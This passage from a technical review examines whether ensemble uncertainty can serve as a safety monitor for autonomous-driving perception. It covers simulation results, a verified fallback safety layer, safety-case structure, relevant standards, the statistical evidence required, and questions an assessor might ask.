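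Dangerous errors are much rarer than these false alarms. If a dangerous error occurs every 100 hours, and the monitor catches all of them but also raises one false alarm an hour, 99% of its alarms are false. Drivers will probably learn to ignore such a warning. If the car brakes automatically at every alarm, the monitor creates a risk of rear-end collisions.

### Predicting driving failures in simulation

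Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, tested whether the spread rises before a car leaves the road. They used a driving simulator and DAVE-2, a small network that turns a camera image directly into a steering angle. They trained 138 of these networks on sunny driving, combined them into ensembles of 2 to 120 members, and used the variance of the steering angles as the spread. They compared the ensembles with dropout and two earlier monitors, SelfOracle and ThirdEye. SelfOracle uses a network to reconstruct the camera image and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of unfamiliar input. ThirdEye uses maps of the image regions that influence the steering.

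The recordings contained 265 failures at 30 miles per hour. Some happened in darkness or severe weather, some in milder rain, fog or snow, and some in sunshine with deliberately faulty steering networks. The monitor took the highest uncertainty in each second and compared it with a threshold. To set the threshold, Grewal and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to values from normal sunny driving and chose the value that only 0.1% of normal seconds should exceed for the ensembles, and 1% for dropout.

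The table gives the share of failures for which an alarm went off about one, two or three seconds in advance, averaged over the three kinds of failure. The last column gives the share of alarms that were correct, averaged over the three warning times.

| Method | 1 s before | 2 s before | 3 s before | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 100% | 98% | 88% | 79% |
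| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

The ensembles gave far fewer false alarms than dropout at similar detection rates. Five members took 2.5 milliseconds per image and 32 dropout passes took 13.6, but DAVE-2 is so small that these times are a poor guide to how long object detectors would take. According to earlier work in the same simulator, a three-second warning is enough to avoid a failure at this speed. The five-member ensemble failed to give that warning for 16% of failures overall and 30% of failures in mild weather.

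In severe weather, only 42% of the alarms from the five- and ten-member ensembles were correct, although the paper's abstract states that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms. In normal driving, a threshold exceeded in 0.1% of seconds would still produce 3.6 false alarms an hour, and the 1% used for dropout would produce 36. These rates are uncertain because the thresholds come from one sunny simulation for each kind of failure, so the extreme values depend heavily on the assumed gamma distribution.

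Grewal and colleagues also report each method at the threshold that worked best on the test failures, which makes all the results somewhat optimistic. The recordings came from an earlier study, so the new ensembles were not steering when the failures happened, and no car slowed down in response to an alarm. A steering network produces an output for every image, so its ensemble always has a spread, whereas an object detector's ensemble has none for a pedestrian whom all members miss.

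Most of the weather failures involved changes to the whole image, which may be the easiest kind to detect. In Khan and Šiljak's more recent robot experiment, a slippery floor changed how the object moved but not how the scene looked, and the alarm went off less often than normal.

Ensemble members can also disagree because several choices are equally good. In *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) trained agents by trial and error (reinforcement learning) to cross a 10-by-10 grid. Where two directions were equally good, different agents chose different ones even in familiar surroundings. A monitor based on their disagreement reduced the probability of hitting an unfamiliar obstacle from 4.2% to 0.39%, with false alarms in 11.5% of cases. Subtracting the disagreement that a familiar obstacle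 in the same place would cause reduced the probability to 0.25%, with slightly fewer false alarms. However, the subtraction requires knowing which obstacle is unfamiliar, and Eilers and colleagues assumed that every alarm leads the agent safely around the obstacle. Path planners face the same problem when a car could pass an obstacle on either side. The problem matters less for object detectors, because an object normally has one correct class and position.

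### A separately verified safety layer

Another way to handle errors is to accept that the network will sometimes fail and add a simpler system with provable behaviour. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues take this approach in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). They accept that ensembles and similar methods can flag unreliable outputs, but object that uncertainty estimates give no deterministic guarantee, meaning one that holds whenever its stated conditions are met.

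The safety layer finds obstacles by grouping laser-scanner points geometrically, without a neural network. Earlier work proved that this method detects every obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. For example, with k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, it always detects an obstacle half a metre high at up to 30 metres. By the stopping-distance formula, a car with a reaction time of one second can stop within 30 metres from about 53 km/h on a dry road. The safety layer brakes when it detects an obstacle that the network misses, so it also covers objects that all members of an ensemble would miss.

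Bansal and colleagues tested this in a simulator. They recorded the network's driving commands on an empty road, then placed an obstacle on the road and replayed the commands. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without the safety layer and in none with it. With the obstacle in the next lane, an older version of the safety layer braked so often that the car finished only one of ten runs. The car finished seven with a newer version, which uses the network's lane detection to judge whether an obstacle is in the way.

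Standards normally forbid a safety layer from using the outputs of a network that cannot be verified. Bansal and colleagues cite ISO 26262 and DO-178C, an aviation software standard, for this rule. They prove that the safety layer can use lane detection and keep its guarantee against obstacle-detection failures, as long as lane detection works and neither function depends on the other's output. In their test, however, both outputs came from one network, so a fault in a shared part could affect both, and the guarantee does not cover that case.

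The guarantee also holds only if the sensors work and obstacles stand still or move away. It does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road, and the safety layer cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a parked car. An ensemble can warn in such cases, though without a guarantee. A vehicle can use both the safety layer and the ensemble, because the safety layer does not depend on the ensemble's spread.

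### What a safety case contains

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) follows ISO in defining assurance as good reasons to trust that a claim is true or will come true. A safety case starts with a main claim, for example that the remaining risk of hitting a pedestrian is acceptably low. Its writers divide this into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence, and they state every assumption. They often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard format.

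In Burton and Herd's example, the narrower claims are that the requirements are complete, the data are suitable, the design keeps errors low, the tests show sufficient performance, and measures in operation deal with any remaining errors. Uncertainty estimates can support the claims about design and operation, where they can trigger a fallback. For protective measures in the design, Burton and Herd ask for evidence of which types of remaining errors the measures mitigate, and what proportion. An AUROC does not give this proportion because it only describes a ranking.

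### What the standards cover

Patel and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 divides driving scenarios into four groups, by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. A large spread on unlabelled recordings can help developers discover an unknown hazardous scenario. The risk falls only when they improve the detector, limit the speed or exclude the condition from the ODD.

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI in series-production road vehicles. ISO published it in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard. According to its introduction, AI applications are too varied and change too quickly for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk. The specification therefore concentrates on principles for building a separate safety argument for each project.

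The specification covers AI that performs a vehicle function and AI used as a safety mechanism. An ensemble used as a monitor is a safety mechanism, so developers should set safety requirements for it as well as for the detector. The specification also has sections on managing uncertainty when deriving requirements, combining numerical targets with qualitative arguments, and periodically re-evaluating the safety argument while vehicles are in use. Alarm records from the fleet would be natural evidence for this re-evaluation.

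Sicking and colleagues also mention UL 4600, a 2020 standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products. They say developers have to turn general requirements, such as "contribute to defensive driving", into measurable criteria for an uncertainty estimate before choosing a method. For example, a monitor might have to raise an alarm for 95% of dangerous errors at least two seconds before they would cause a collision, and raise at most one false alarm in ten hours.

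### Four claims and the evidence they need

Showing that a perception element is accurate enough requires labelled tests of its misses and false reports. Burton (2023), in *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, a talk based on the paper with Herd, gives an example of an accuracy requirement: in any sequence of N images, the element must detect each pedestrian within the critical range often enough, and with a small enough position error, to avoid a collision.

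The test results also have to reflect how often each condition occurs in operation. Suppose the error rate is 8% at night and 2% by day. The average is 5% if half of the test scenes are at night, but it would be 3.2% for a fleet that drives at night 20% of the time. The spread cannot support the claim of accuracy, though a large spread can count against it.

Developers who claim to know the conditions in which the element is weak need a list of those conditions, test results for each, and a reason to believe the list is complete. The spread is most useful for extending the list. For example, if engineers examine 500 recorded scenes with a large spread and find that 60 show signs in front of a low sun, they can test that condition separately and decide what to do about it.

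The networks in an ensemble can all make the same error, which leaves the spread small, so the engineers also have to label a random sample of the scenes with a small spread. If they label 300 independent scenes and find no serious error, they can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of all such scenes contain one. A fleet that records millions of these scenes could still have tens of thousands with a serious error.

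A spread-based monitor most directly supports the claim that the vehicle raises an alarm when the element is likely to be wrong. The evidence has to include the share of dangerous errors that trigger an alarm in time, for each error type and condition, the number of false alarms per hour, and tests of the vehicle's reaction. Suppose the element makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours. If the monitor catches 90% of these errors, and every alarm prevents the harm, one dangerous error per 10,000 hours remains. If 30% of the errors occur in unfamiliar conditions, where the monitor catches only half, and it catches 90% of the rest, it catches 78% overall, and one dangerous error per about 4,500 hours remains.

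To show with 95% confidence that the monitor catches at least 90% of dangerous errors, developers need to test it on at least 29 independent ones, and it must catch them all. Few test fleets will record that many of each type, so developers will need simulated or staged errors and a reason to believe these resemble real ones. Errors that produce no detection must count as uncaught unless another system covers them.

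The spread is least useful for supporting the claim that unknown conditions are rare. Few alarms may mean that few unknown conditions occur, or that the ensemble members agree even when such conditions occur. Better evidence comes from having people sort a random sample of independent scenes by condition. The standard Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next scene shows a new condition is roughly the number of conditions seen exactly once, divided by the number of scenes. If 12 conditions occur exactly once in 10,000 scenes, the estimate is 0.12%. At that rate, a car that encounters 100 independent scenes an hour would meet a new condition about every eight hours.

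The estimate requires random selection, so the sample cannot consist of scenes selected for a large spread. The estimate also depends on how finely people divide the conditions, covers only the places and seasons in the sample, and does not show how many of the new conditions are dangerous. In operation, alarms can still disprove the claim if they lead engineers to many unlisted conditions.

### Uncertainty about the argument itself

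A safety case can be wrong even if every measurement in it is correct. Burton and Herd examine three kinds of assertion in a safety case: that the stated context and assumptions are right, that the evidence is sound, and that the conclusion follows from the evidence. Their examples include a pedestrian detector with a separate check for inputs unlike the training data. The same kinds of assertion can also be wrong when developers use an ensemble as that check.

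The context is uncertain because nobody can define precisely which inputs are unfamiliar, or even list everything that counts as a pedestrian. Burton and Herd suggest restricting where the vehicle operates and simplifying the requirement so that the element has to detect all obstacles, human or not.

The evidence that ensemble spread detects unfamiliar inputs is weak because truly unfamiliar inputs are rare. Developers can add synthetic ones, but must then show that these resemble what the vehicle will encounter. Even a perfect check for unfamiliar inputs might not make the vehicle much safer, because most dangerous errors might occur on familiar ones. Burton and Herd recommend targeted experiments to measure how often unfamiliar inputs occur and how often they cause errors.

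They also use a scale with four levels of uncertainty: random variation, limited statistical confidence, incomplete evidence, and insufficient knowledge of how the system and its surroundings work. A confidence interval covers only the first two. For example, a million summer frames can give a very narrow interval for a monitor's detection rate, but that interval does not include uncertainty about winter. Developers can state next to each interval which conditions the data represent and why they expect the result to hold elsewhere.

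Burton and Herd give no formula for combining these uncertainties into one number, and they doubt that a quantitative score for the whole argument would be reliable, because its inputs would also rest on judgement. They recommend starting with limited conditions, collecting evidence in operation, and relaxing the limits as confidence grows. In the talk, Burton says that simple regression models in control software are among the easier cases for a safety argument, and that deep networks that predict pedestrians are among the hardest.

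Eilers and colleagues follow a similar cycle, based on Burton's *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022). They measure the error rate, look for causes, add a safeguard and measure again. With an assumed limit of 0.3% on missed obstacles, their first monitor failed at 0.39% and the improved one passed at 0.25%. False alarms remained at 11%, which would require another round if the safety case also limited them. Developers who repeat this cycle need fresh test data for the final measurement, because a monitor adjusted to one set of errors may do less well on others.

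### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who has to judge an ensemble-based claim can start with these questions:

- Which training data, pretrained weights and sensors do the members have in common?
- Is the spread based on all detections, or only on those that passed a vote or a confidence threshold?
- How many labelled objects did every member miss, and which other system would detect them?
- Does the spread reveal errors that the mean score, the total entropy or the distance to the object does not?
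- How many independent drives support the threshold in each condition of the ODD?
- In the worst of these conditions, what share of dangerous errors triggers an alarm early enough for the vehicle to react?
- How many false alarms per hour occur in continuous driving, and what does the vehicle do each time?
- Which changes to the networks, sensors or ODD require new tests, and who decides whether the vehicle may keep operating until they are complete?
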